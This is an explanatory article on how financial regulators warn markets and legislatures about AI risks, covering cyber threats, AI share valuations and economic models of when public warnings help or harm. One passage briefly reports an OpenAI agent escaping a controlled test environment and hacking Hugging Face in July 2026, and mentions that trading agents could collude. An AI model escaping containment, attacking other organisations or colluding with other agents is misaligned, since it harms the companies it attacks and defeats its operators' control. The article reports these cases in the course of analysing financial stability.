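# How Financial Regulators Communicate About AI Risks to Markets and Legislatures

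## Who warns about AI in finance, and whom they address

Central banks, finance ministries and market regulators regularly warn the public about threats to financial stability, meaning the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through shocks. In 2025 and 2026, many of their warnings concerned artificial intelligence. One prominent warning came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the financial system and reports to the G20 group of large economies. On 31 August 2026, it published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England. Bailey wrote about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The FSB (2026) wrote in its press release, "The most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk."

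Bailey's letter was addressed to finance ministers and central bank governors, and he wanted them to support the safe release and deployment of new models. He wanted financial firms to be able to recover from an attack. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), that includes rebuilding critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. Bailey gave investors no instructions, but he warned in the same letter that borrowing, high valuations and optimism about AI might amplify a fall in share prices, which gives investors who believe him a reason to sell.

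The sentence's meaning also shifted slightly in Reuters' report. In the press release, it follows a remark about frontier models, so it reads most naturally as a ranking of the dangers those models pose. Seers, reporting the same day, called the top danger the most immediate concern for the global financial system, which would place it above the fragile government debt markets that Bailey also listed.

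### Who can make rules and who can only warn

The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but it cannot compel anyone to act. It describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members agree on standards and then write them into their own rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reviews their economies, conducts Early Warning Exercises with the FSB but cannot write rules for banks either.

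The bodies that regulate firms directly set the binding rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve regulates large banking groups, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate the securities and derivatives markets. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. When one of these bodies raises a concern with a firm, the firm knows that inspections or orders may follow.

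Other bodies look at the financial system as a whole, and their powers differ a good deal. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to UK financial stability, can give the PRA and the FCA binding directions, for example on how much capital banks must hold against losses. It can also make recommendations to them on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a regulator that declines must give its reasons publicly. It can make only general recommendations to everybody else, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page.

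The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has a similar purpose and much less power. The Treasury Secretary chairs it and the heads of the federal financial regulators sit on it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) states that it "is not a regulator". Its rule-making power is mostly the power to designate large non-bank firms for Federal Reserve regulation, by a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury Secretary. It has designated four firms, and all four designations had ended by 2018. It has used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency only once in fifteen years, for money market funds in 2012. An FSOC warning therefore has force only if the members act on it with their own agencies' powers, and in practice the chair decides what the council discusses.

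The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the European Union for systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and impairs the whole financial system. It can address warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states and supervisors, and it can send a confidential warning to the Council of the EU when it expects an emergency. EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board* states that those who receive a recommendation must comply or explain why they have not. In June 2026, the ESRB issued a warning on frontier AI, a milder step than a recommendation, and promised to reassess every quarter.

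Finance ministries rarely write the detailed rules for banks, but they propose laws and control public money. Listeners therefore search a finance minister's words for hints about what the government may do.

Nearly all of these powers apply to financial firms, and few apply to the companies that build frontier models. This explains much about Bailey's letter. A financial regulator can order a bank to patch its software, but it can influence how a model comes onto the market only by persuading the rest of government. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

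### The channels, from a closed room to a witness table

The closed briefing is the most informal channel. In one example, officials met large banks in April 2026. Nobody publishes a text, and officials speak directly to people who can fix something. These briefings are not supposed to affect prices, but word gets out. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to a private gathering of hedge fund investors and dismissed the idea that the AI investment boom poses a systemic risk. Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026) made his remarks public. FSOC meetings may also be closed, in which case the public depends on a Treasury summary. One such summary, carried by Newsroom America, disclosed that the council had discussed AI's financial impact at a meeting on 15 July.

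A supervisory letter tells firms what their supervisor expects, usually without making a new rule. Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent one such letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, to the chief executives of the euro area's large banks on 7 July. Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, named responsibilities and deadlines. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months to make room for the work, which is fairly good evidence that it was serious about the request. Investors can read the letter on the ECB's website, but a letter about patching software gives traders little to act on. Any effect on prices is likely to come slowly, through banks' spending.

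Speeches reach markets faster because news agencies often have the text by the time the speaker stands up. A new remark can affect prices within minutes, so the journalists and analysts outside matter more than the audience in the hall. Officials can also use a speech or a published remark to go further than their institution has. At the end of June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, called this her first signal that AI might need rules of its own. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said at the start of his 16 November speech that it was his fourth in a year to be exclusively about AI (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

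A financial stability report is a central bank's regular account of the dangers it sees to the financial system. The Bank of England publishes one twice a year. Analysts and bank risk departments study it, while most other people learn about it from headlines. Traders know the publication date in advance and prepare for it, so any new information should affect prices almost immediately. Much of the report repeats earlier editions because the Bank's Financial Policy Committee carries over its list of vulnerabilities.

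A letter to ministers has few addressees but reaches many more readers once it is published. Bailey's was two pages long, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. He sent it on 28 August, Vasques (2026) reports in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, three days before investors saw it. News agencies carried it within hours of publication. Bailey returned to the subject in October, when Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, listed AI among the risks the FSB highlighted, alongside private credit and volatile government bonds.

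Testimony is the most formal channel because officials answer lawmakers in person, sometimes under oath. It is also the hardest to control, since a witness can prepare an opening statement but must answer questions live, and traders hear an unguarded answer immediately. US law requires the Treasury Secretary to testify when FSOC's annual report appears, although Congress has not always held the hearings. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans both raised anxieties about AI when Bessent appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026.

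Authorities can use several channels at once, with a separate text for each audience. On 7 July 2026 the ESRB published its warning to the authorities and the ECB sent its letter to the banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) also mentions a press release in which the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities supported the warning.

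### What the warnings are about

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) gives the fullest account of how AI could cause cyber and operational failures. People used to find serious flaws in widely used software only rarely, and the software's maker usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone disclosed it. Experts needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. Frontier models can do that in minutes or hours, and they are likely to find many more flaws. Banks test each patch before they install it, because a bad patch can itself bring a system down. If too many urgent patches arrive together, a bank must either leave flaws unpatched or cut the tests short. Since banks share software and rent computing from the same few suppliers, they may all face that choice in the same week. In the United States, fear of an outage that would stop banks from sending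 money helped trigger Bessent's concern about AI, as Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*.

The ESRB's board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June 2026, up from "elevated" in March, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). The board expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, whereas the Bank of England thought it unclear in July which side better AI would favour. At the end of August, The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reported that software companies were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The warnings are based mainly on what the models can do, and much less on losses that banks have already suffered.

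A second worry is that investors have paid too much for AI companies, or lent them too much. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the cloud company's services. Each firm's results then depend on the other's, so poor results at one hurt both. In remarks published on 9 November, Bailey said the danger is that returns disappoint or public trust weakens, but he also credited AI investment with helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Bessent told his hedge fund audience that he does not regard the boom as a systemic risk. He and Bailey disagree about how profitable AI will be, which supervisors cannot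 determine by inspecting banks.

Financial firms are starting to use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If many firms build their agents on the same few models and feed them the same news, the agents may all sell the same asset at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looked at this risk in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that one FPC member, Jonathan Hall, also thinks trading agents could collude and could threaten liquidity, the willingness of traders to buy when others need to sell. If firms rely on a few model providers, the failure of one could also stop work at many firms. These dangers are further off than the cyber threat. The Bank's *Response to TSC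 inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a committee of Parliament, predicts that the risks will increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI.

Recently, the authorities have also warned about the conduct of AI agents themselves, which can do harm without an attacker. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Bailey's August letter did not address the incident directly. By November, the FPC was citing recent incidents that showed the difficulty of "aligning and controlling" agents, individually and in groups. This means getting them to do what their operators intend and stopping them when they do not.

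### Bank runs and leverage

A warning can itself do damage, because even a sound bank can fail. A bank might have £100 million of deposits and £8 million of its owners' money, with £10 million kept in cash and the other £98 million lent out for years. Depositors can withdraw at any time, but the bank cannot call in its loans, and if it must sell them in a hurry it gets perhaps 80p in the pound.

Suppose depositors withdraw £40 million. The bank pays out its £10 million of cash and sells £37.5 million of loans for the other £30 million. It still has £60.5 million of loans against £60 million of deposits, so it just survives. If they withdraw £50 million instead, the bank must sell £50 million of loans for £40 million. That leaves £48 million of loans against £50 million of deposits, so the bank is insolvent, even though nothing was wrong with the loans in either case. A depositor who expects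 half of the others to withdraw is therefore right to withdraw first, which is how a run happens. Deposit insurance and emergency central bank lending are public promises of money or liquidity that act as a backstop, limiting the damage if confidence fails. They also give depositors less reason to rush to withdraw.

A cyberattack could also start a run. The Record cites a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure, customers stop trusting their account balances, and mass withdrawals follow.

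Leverage means investing with borrowed money, and it can turn a modest fall in prices into a steep one. An investor who puts in £20 and borrows £80 owns £100 of shares, five times her own money. If the shares fall by 10%, she has £90 of shares and still owes £80. She has lost half her money, and her holdings are now nine times the £10 she has left. To get back to five times, as her lender may insist, she must sell £40 of shares into a falling market. Her sale pushes the price down further, which forces the next borrower to sell. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost 10% and could have held on to them.

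Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which Bailey singled out in August, are designed so that they must sell when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return on £100 of its investors' money holds £200 of exposure. After a 10% fall it has £80 of investors' money and £180 of exposure, so it must sell £20 the same day to get back to double. Forced selling of this kind is a large part of what regulators fear in a "disorderly correction", their term for a fast, steep fall that disrupts markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of July recorded a "substantial increase" in the use of leverage in equity markets. By November, the Bank's market contacts had suggested that hedge funds cutting their leverage had helped to push up French government bond yields. The effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited.

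## Deciding whether to warn: the costs of alarm and of silence

An authority worried about AI can warn people, reassure them or keep quiet. A warning may set off the withdrawals and forced sales that the authority fears, but silence may leave banks unprepared for an attack they could have survived.

A short calculation can compare warning with staying silent. Suppose a crisis has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A warning gives people time to prepare, which cuts the loss by a share e if the crisis comes. The warning costs K, which includes the money banks spend on precautions and the useful investments that frightened people put off. It may also raise the probability of a crisis by q, because some people respond by withdrawing their money or selling assets.

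Without a warning, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is (p + q)(1 − e)L, plus the cost K. The authority should therefore warn if

p·e·L − q(1 − e)L > K.

Here p·e·L is the loss that preparation prevents, and q(1 − e)L is the loss the warning adds by making a crisis more likely.

With invented figures of L = 100, e = 5% and K = 1, a warning that cannot cause a crisis (q = 0) prevents an expected loss of 5p, so it is worth giving when p is above 20%. If the warning raises the probability of a crisis by two percentage points (q = 2%), it adds 1.9 to the expected loss. It must then prevent at least 2.9 (1.9 plus K), which raises the threshold to 58%. Each further percentage point of q adds 19 points to the threshold, and above a q of about 4.2%, no value of p justifies a warning.

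A larger potential crisis lowers the threshold much less when the warning itself might trigger the crisis. If L is 1,000 and K is still 1, the threshold falls to 2% when q = 0 but only to 40% when q = 2%, because the crisis that the warning might trigger is also ten times as large. When q is 2%, the threshold falls much further if people can do something useful with the warning. Raising e from 5% to 20%, with L back at 100, brings the threshold down to 13%.

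This is why cyber warnings are easier to justify than warnings about share prices. A bank that hears about AI-assisted attacks can patch its software and test its backups, so e may be large. Attackers learn little from a general warning, so q is usually near zero, and it may even be negative because some attacks on better-defended banks will fail. The exception is a warning that names the software or the bank and so points attackers to a weakness. The ECB's July letter did not single out any bank.

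An investor who hears that AI shares are overpriced can sell, but somebody else has to buy, so investors as a group cannot get out this way. For the system as a whole, e is small unless the warning comes early enough for people to pay down their borrowing gradually. Selling is also the event that regulators fear, so q is above zero. Bailey's August letter covered both overpriced AI shares and cyber risk, although the case for speaking about cyber risk was much stronger.

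An important limitation of the rule is that it treats a crisis today as just as bad as a crisis later. If a warning causes a 10% fall in share prices now but prevents a 40% fall in two years, when investors have borrowed more, it has done some good. Nobody can measure p for AI either, because there is no record of past AI crises to count. The rule is still useful for locating disagreements. Two officials who agree on how likely a crisis is may disagree about whether to mention it because they differ on q.

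### Why people overreact to official statements

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed how a public statement can do harm even if it is honest and everyone who hears it is rational. A public signal is information that everyone receives and that everyone knows the others have received. Their model builds on Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that most other entrants pick.

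In the model, a large number of people each choose an action, such as what price to pay for AI shares. Each wants to be close to the truth and also close to what everybody else does. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they want to match others. Everyone sees the same public signal, which has precision α, and each person also has private information, which has precision β. Both contain random errors. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a precise signal has small errors.

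If people cared only about the truth, they would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). Because they also want to be close to each other, they give it a larger weight, α/[α + β(1 − r)]. Suppose a trader reads a pessimistic official report but her own research is optimistic. She expects other traders to be more pessimistic than she is, because they have read the report and have not seen her research. She wants her decision to be close to theirs, so she gives the report more weight than its accuracy justifies. Every other trader does the same, so any mistake in the report affects everyone's decisions at once.

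Morris and Shin measure the social loss by how far people's actions end up from the truth. They leave out the gains from matching others, because one person's gain there is another's loss. The expected loss is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Precision of the public signal (α) | Weight people give it | Weight its precision justifies | Expected loss |
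| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

A poor signal, with α at 0.125, makes things worse than no signal because people give it three times the weight they should. If they gave it the correct weight of 11%, the loss would fall to 0.89, so the information itself has some value.

Morris and Shin concluded that where private investors are already very well informed, officials should add public information only if it is very precise. They gave the example of Australia, which moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile. They noted that a central bank has very good information about its own intentions, but on the right level of share prices, "it is far from clear that central bankers are better placed to judge". The same doubt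 applies when a central bank governor comments on AI valuations.

The incentive to match others varies between markets. In a variation of the model where people gain by acting differently from the crowd, Morris and Shin found that they rely too heavily on their private information. Patient investors who buy when others sell are in roughly that position, while borrowers are in the opposite one because other people's sales can force them to sell too. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) found more generally that a stronger incentive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy as a whole more volatile. An official statement about AI shares is therefore most likely to cause an overreaction when investors have borrowed heavily, which is also when regulators most want to speak.

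### Does a regulator know enough to speak?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that borrows the original paper's title, argued that the model actually supports openness. He used the same model to work out how imprecise the public signal must be before a little more precision does harm. The ratio of public to private precision, α/β, must be below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most one eighth, at r = 0.75. The central bank's typical error would therefore have to be at least about 2.8 times as large as a private investor's.

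Svensson thought this extremely unlikely. Central banks spend far more studying the economy than any private investor, and he cited research by Christina and David Romer that found the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. If the public signal is as precise as private information, publishing it is always better than withholding it.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed out that the threshold for publishing at all is higher than one eighth. Publishing is better than silence only if α/β, the precision of the public signal relative to private information, is above 2r − 1. At r = 0.75, the public signal must be at least half as precise as private information, so its typical error can be at most 1.4 times as large. At r = 0.95, it must be at least 90% as precise.

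Svensson's argument is harder to apply to AI than to inflation or growth, because AI companies know much more about their models than financial regulators do. The Federal Reserve has lacked access to at least one frontier model. But β measures what the typical investor knows, and most investors do not work at AI companies, so the relevant comparison is between what the regulator knows and what the people who will act on its statements know.

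The result of that comparison depends on the subject. Regulators collect confidential data on banks' software suppliers and hedge funds' borrowing, and no single investor can see as much. But a specialist fund could easily be 1.4 times as accurate as a central bank in forecasting AI companies' profits. A regulator therefore has a good case for publishing what it knows about who has borrowed against AI shares, and a much weaker case for publishing its opinion of what those shares are worth.

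Svensson points out that even a weak opinion may do no harm, because some public information always exists. Suppose company accounts and news reports already give public information a precision of α = 0.5, and a regulator adds an independent signal with a precision of only 0.05. With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the expected loss falls from 1.00 to 0.96.

That improvement requires people to know how poor the new signal is. In the model, everyone knows α exactly, but in practice the Bank of England's accuracy on AI is unknown, and people may trust its warnings about AI because of its record on other subjects. If they believe a signal with a precision of 0.05 is much more precise, the warning can do harm that neither side of this debate included in its calculations.

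The original model also assumes that the regulator's errors are unrelated to investors' errors. Morris and colleagues worked through an example in which everyone, including the central bank, partly shares a mistake in the conventional wisdom. The central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains part of that mistake, or a less accurate estimate that is independent of it. In one version of the example, publishing the best estimate leads to a loss of about 0.39, compared with about 0.35 for the less accurate one. Svensson replied in a footnote that publishing the best estimate is better if the shared mistake is smaller, an assumption he considered more sensible.

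The problem of shared mistakes applies to AI because the Bank of England learns partly from its market contacts. If those contacts share a view that is too optimistic or too gloomy, the Bank will repeat it to them with its own authority. Prices will move towards the Bank's view, and its staff may take the movement as confirmation. Morris and colleagues warned that the better a central bank is at shaping beliefs, "the more the central bank will see merely its own reflection".

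The decision to warn also depends on what else the authority can do. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) gave the central bank in their model the power to act on the economy directly, and found that this considerably strengthens the original case against publishing. A regulator worried about banks' lending to AI companies has such powers, since it can ask for more capital. It has almost none over the release of a frontier model, so it has to rely more on communication there.

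### Disclosing which banks are weak

Regulators also have to decide what to say about individual firms, not just the market as a whole. Most of the research on this concerns stress tests, in which a regulator calculates how much capital each bank would have left after a hypothetical disaster. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, favour disclosure because it promotes financial stability, but they see several drawbacks. Managers may put passing the test ahead of running the bank well. Investors may overreact, as in the beauty contest. Traders may also do less research of their own, so supervisors can learn less from market prices.

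Disclosure can also stop banks from insuring one another. Suppose ten banks each have £8 million of capital, and one of them will lose £20 million, but nobody knows which. If they agree in advance to share the loss, each pays £2 million and all ten survive. If the regulator names the unlucky bank first, the other nine have no reason to agree, and the tenth fails. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

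Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, modelled this effect and found that some disclosure is still necessary at times. For example, suppose that two of the ten banks will each lose £45 million. Sharing the total would cost every bank £9 million, more than its capital, so none would agree to it. If the regulator names one of the two, the remaining nine can share the second bank's loss at £5 million each and survive. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, similarly concluded that regulators should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what they know in bad times.

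Cyber risk partly fits the stress-test model. If a supervisor tested banks' defences with a frontier AI model and published the scores, the weakest banks would have trouble buying cyber insurance. But in the stress-test model, publishing a bank's name does not change which bank suffers the loss, whereas a hacker who reads the scores will choose a target from the bottom of the list. The stress-test model therefore understates the harm from disclosure when the danger comes from an attacker.

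*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) finds that investors take a regulator's silence about individual banks as a good sign. In the paper's model, investors must decide whether to renew their short-term loans to banks. When banks are healthy on average, investors lend to all of them, and the regulator stays silent because identifying the weak ones would only cause runs. When the average is poor, investors who cannot tell the banks apart will run on every bank, so the regulator identifies the weak ones to save the good ones.

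The regulator knows more than investors do about average conditions across the system. Investors take its silence as good news and conclude that conditions have become bad if it starts publishing details, so the regulator is tempted to keep quiet for too long. Because investors understand this temptation, silence reassures them less than it would if they could trust the regulator to speak in time, and a run on the whole system becomes more likely.

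The result changes if the regulator can credibly publish a figure for the whole system without naming any banks. A regulator with an excellent figure will publish it to calm investors. Investors then suspect that a silent regulator has a worse figure, so a regulator with a merely good one publishes too. As this repeats with weaker figures, silence becomes alarming, and Bouvard and colleagues conclude that system-wide information tends to come out.

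A regulator can keep a vague worry about AI to itself without anyone drawing conclusions. Most AI warnings are about the whole system, which might suggest that regulators will hide little, but that holds only if the regulator has a figure that it can prove and that investors know it has. No such figure exists for AI risk. Once a regulator has started to speak about AI, it is harder to go quiet without people reading something into it. If the Bank of England left AI out of its next *Financial Stability Report*, readers would notice and might well take the omission as an all-clear.

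A regulator could escape the temptation by committing in advance. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, Chaigneau compares the problem to inflation policy, where central banks could keep their promises once governments had made them independent. The ESRB's promise to reassess its AI warning every quarter is a modest example, because the board has to return to the subject even when that is inconvenient. FSOC would find it harder to make such a commitment because the Treasury Secretary chairs it.

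### How a backstop lets an authority say more

Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) argue in *Runs versus Lemons* that how much bad news a government can safely publish depends on its ability to pay for the consequences. The "lemons" are bad assets that buyers cannot tell from good ones. When lenders cannot identify the strong banks, they charge every bank a high interest rate, the strong ones refuse to borrow, and lending dries up. A government can restart lending by publishing what it knows, but depositors may then run on the banks it has shown to be weak.

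A government with strong finances can risk publishing information about individual banks because it can guarantee deposits if a run begins. A government with weak finances cannot afford that guarantee, so it keeps quiet about individual banks and supports lending in other ways, such as guaranteeing new loans. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues show that the financially weaker government can end up spending more on average, because the stronger one's disclosures may make a bailout unnecessary.

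They developed the theory partly to explain the stress tests that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve published its results bank by bank in May 2009, and many observers credit them with restoring confidence. European supervisors ran tests the same year but did not publish the results. They published results in 2010, but that test covered only part of the risk from banks' holdings of government debt. In 2014, after the euro area had set up a shared rescue fund and the ECB had promised to support government bonds if necessary, the ECB ran a much more rigorous review. The timing fits the theory, but the ECB was also about to take over supervision of those banks and would have wanted an honest account of them anyway.

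In the decision rule, a backstop mainly reduces q, the chance that a warning triggers a crisis. With the original figures, cutting q from 2% to 1% lowers the threshold for speaking from 58% to 39%. The ability to act also matters when no public money is at stake. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the Slippery Slope toward a Bank Run*, Goldstein advises regulators to announce a problem at a bank together with the steps they are taking to fix it. If they cannot do that, he advises publishing only system-wide results.

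Existing backstops cover AI risk poorly. Deposit insurance and central bank lending protect banks, but much of the danger from a fall in AI share prices lies with hedge funds and other investors who have no such protection. A regulator that warns these investors cannot promise to cover their losses, and such a promise would encourage them to take more risk. In a cyberattack, money may be the wrong remedy. If attackers have overwritten a bank's records, guaranteeing customers their full balances is of little use until someone can establish what those balances were. Clean backups and practice in rebuilding systems come closer to a backstop in that case, and a regulator that knows banks have them can speak more freely.

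### Promising to warn in time

Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, suggest that an authority can reduce q without spending public money through the timing of a warning. In their simplest example, two creditors have lent to a bank that may be good, medium or bad. The good bank survives and the bad one fails whatever the creditors do, but the medium bank survives only if neither creditor runs. A creditor who runs at once gets 1. One who never runs gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails.

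If the regulator announces straight away that the bank is not bad, each creditor may still run for fear that the other will. Basak and Zhou instead have the regulator promise to sound an alarm a short time from now if, and only if, failure has by then become certain, given the state of the bank and any withdrawals so far. A creditor can wait for the announcement and, if the alarm sounds, still get out with slightly less than 1.

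Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank is good, and that waiting costs 0.05 if it fails. Even a creditor who is certain that the other will run now does better to wait. She has a 10% chance of getting 2 and a 90% chance of getting 0.95, which is worth 1.055 on average, compared with 1 for running now. The other creditor can do the same calculation, so both wait. No alarm then sounds unless the bank is bad, and there is no panic.

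Basak and Zhou compare their scheme to stress tests and to the IMF's reviews of government debt. It would work badly for AI share prices, because investors can lose money by waiting in a falling market and can easily reverse a sale. Basak and Zhou note that people who can reverse their decision may run first and come back if no alarm sounds, which can cause the failure. The scheme also requires news to arrive slowly enough for the regulator to make a new announcement after each piece, but important AI news arrives much more often than the ESRB's quarterly reassessments.

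The scheme would suit the hours after a cyberattack better. A supervisor could promise to announce by a fixed time that evening whether a bank's records were intact. Depositors would have a reason to wait, provided the supervisor could find out by then.

### False alarms and failed reassurance

If no crisis follows a warning, listeners may take the next one less seriously. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10% in any year. A careful authority warns in 80% of the years that bring a crisis and in 10% of the other years, while a careless authority warns every year. Listeners start out 90% sure that the authority is careful, so after a first warning they put the chance of a crisis that year at 32%. If no crisis comes, they become less sure that the authority is careful, and a second warning the next year raises their estimate only to 15%. After another quiet year, a third warning raises it to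 11%, barely above the original 10%.

In the decision rule, this loss of credibility reduces e, because people who do not believe a warning do not prepare. If e falls from 5% to 2.5%, the threshold for a harmless warning doubles from 20% to 40%. Credibility also affects q, since people who ignore a warning do not panic. If an authority has raised false alarms about share prices, another warning about them carries little risk but also does little good.

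False alarms are hard to define. If an authority rightly warns whenever the chance of a crisis is above 20%, four out of five warnings issued at that threshold will not be followed by a crisis. Some other warnings will look false because they worked, for example when banks patched their software and the attack failed. A warning that gives no date can never be proved wrong, but listeners may stop paying attention. Regulators who speak about AI several times a year run this risk, and they can reduce it by saying what has changed since the last time.

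An authority may also be tempted to use its credibility to give false reassurance. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* models a supervisor that can distort its stress-test results at a cost. If people trust the supervisor enough, a favorable result for the whole system may prevent bank failures. A supervisor with little credibility cannot stop a system-wide run that way, so it has to publish results for individual banks, truthful or not, and accept runs on some of them. These results are theoretical and do not measure how quickly real supervisors lose trust.

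Reassurance has sometimes proved wrong. Irish banks passed the European stress test of 2010. The following year, according to Bouvard and colleagues, tests run largely by outside advisers found that those banks needed €24 billion of capital. Before the 2008 crisis, as Goldstein recalls in Knowledge at Wharton, people had talked about the weakness of subprime mortgages for some time, but the common view was that any damage would be contained.

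The decision rule also applies to reassurance. Suppose reassurance lowers the chance of a crisis by one percentage point, because fewer people panic, but makes any crisis 10% more costly, because fewer people prepare. The expected loss changes from pL to (p − 1%) × 1.1L, which is lower only if p is below 11%. Reassurance therefore helps when the danger is already small, and an authority that underestimates the danger may offer it when it should not.

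By this reasoning, Bessent's dismissal of systemic risk from the AI boom makes sense if he is right that the risk is low. If he is wrong, investors will have borrowed more in the meantime. As Treasury Secretary, he would then have to calm them after telling them not to worry, and any backstop he announced would depend on their believing him.

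## Wording the warning: how published reports describe the danger

An authority's choice of words affects how likely readers think a crisis is and whether they know how to prepare for one. Because financial stability reports repeat so much from one edition to the next, a sentence that has changed, or has moved from the middle of a report into its summary, is often the best evidence of what officials have become more worried about.

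### From AI inside firms to AI share prices

FSOC named AI as a vulnerability in its December 2023 annual report, which focused on the AI that banks and other financial firms were using. By autumn 2025, the main subject had become the stock market. The FPC warned in October that a sharp correction had become more likely and described the share valuations of AI-focused technology companies as stretched. The same week, the IMF's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier.

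Andrew Bailey was more guarded in his letter to the G20 of 8 October 2025, writing that asset valuations "could now be at odds with" the economic and geopolitical outlook (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The Board's web page introducing the letter, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2025), mentions AI only in the title of an attached report on how financial firms were adopting it.

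*DM BRIEF* (Commons, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Bank of England wrote that the prices of many risky assets "remain materially stretched", particularly those of AI companies' shares. The BBC's headline, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, used the stronger word "bubble". "Stretched" means that prices are high compared with something measurable, such as profits, and they can stay that way for years, whereas "bubble" implies that they will burst. An investor might respond to "stretched" by borrowing less and to "bubble" by selling at once.

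### The FSB's letters of April and August 2026

Bailey's letter for the G20 meeting of 16 April 2026 was mostly about the conflict in the Middle East. He asked for closer monitoring of government bonds, asset valuations and private credit, according to the FSB summary reproduced by the financial news site Mondo Visione (2026). The FSB's main message, which the site also carried in a headline, was that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time.

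The April summary does not mention AI, although Bailey said that month that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, a model built by the AI company Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's later article *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). He can comment on a new model within days as Governor of the Bank of England, but he writes the letters as FSB chair on behalf of an international body, so they probably lag behind his own opinions. Someone who read only the letters would have thought that the concern about AI-assisted hacking arose in August.

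The summary that the Financial Stability Board (2026) published with the August letter repeated April's three subjects, government debt, private credit and valuations, and then added a passage on frontier AI. The press release from the Financial Stability Board (2026) also singled out AI-related investments among the stretched valuations. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* called the focus on AI a departure from Bailey's previous two letters.

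Bailey also wrote differently about leverage. In April the FSB had referred to concentrated leverage among non-bank financial firms, while in August Bailey was concerned about how borrowing combined with other weaknesses. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The issue is not simply that investors are borrowing more." Regulation Tomorrow (2026) adds that he drew particular attention to the investments that AI companies and large cloud providers make in each other, which could carry a shock from one country to another. The FSB's summary no longer mentioned liquidity mismatches, which arise when a fund promises investors their money back faster than it can sell its assets.

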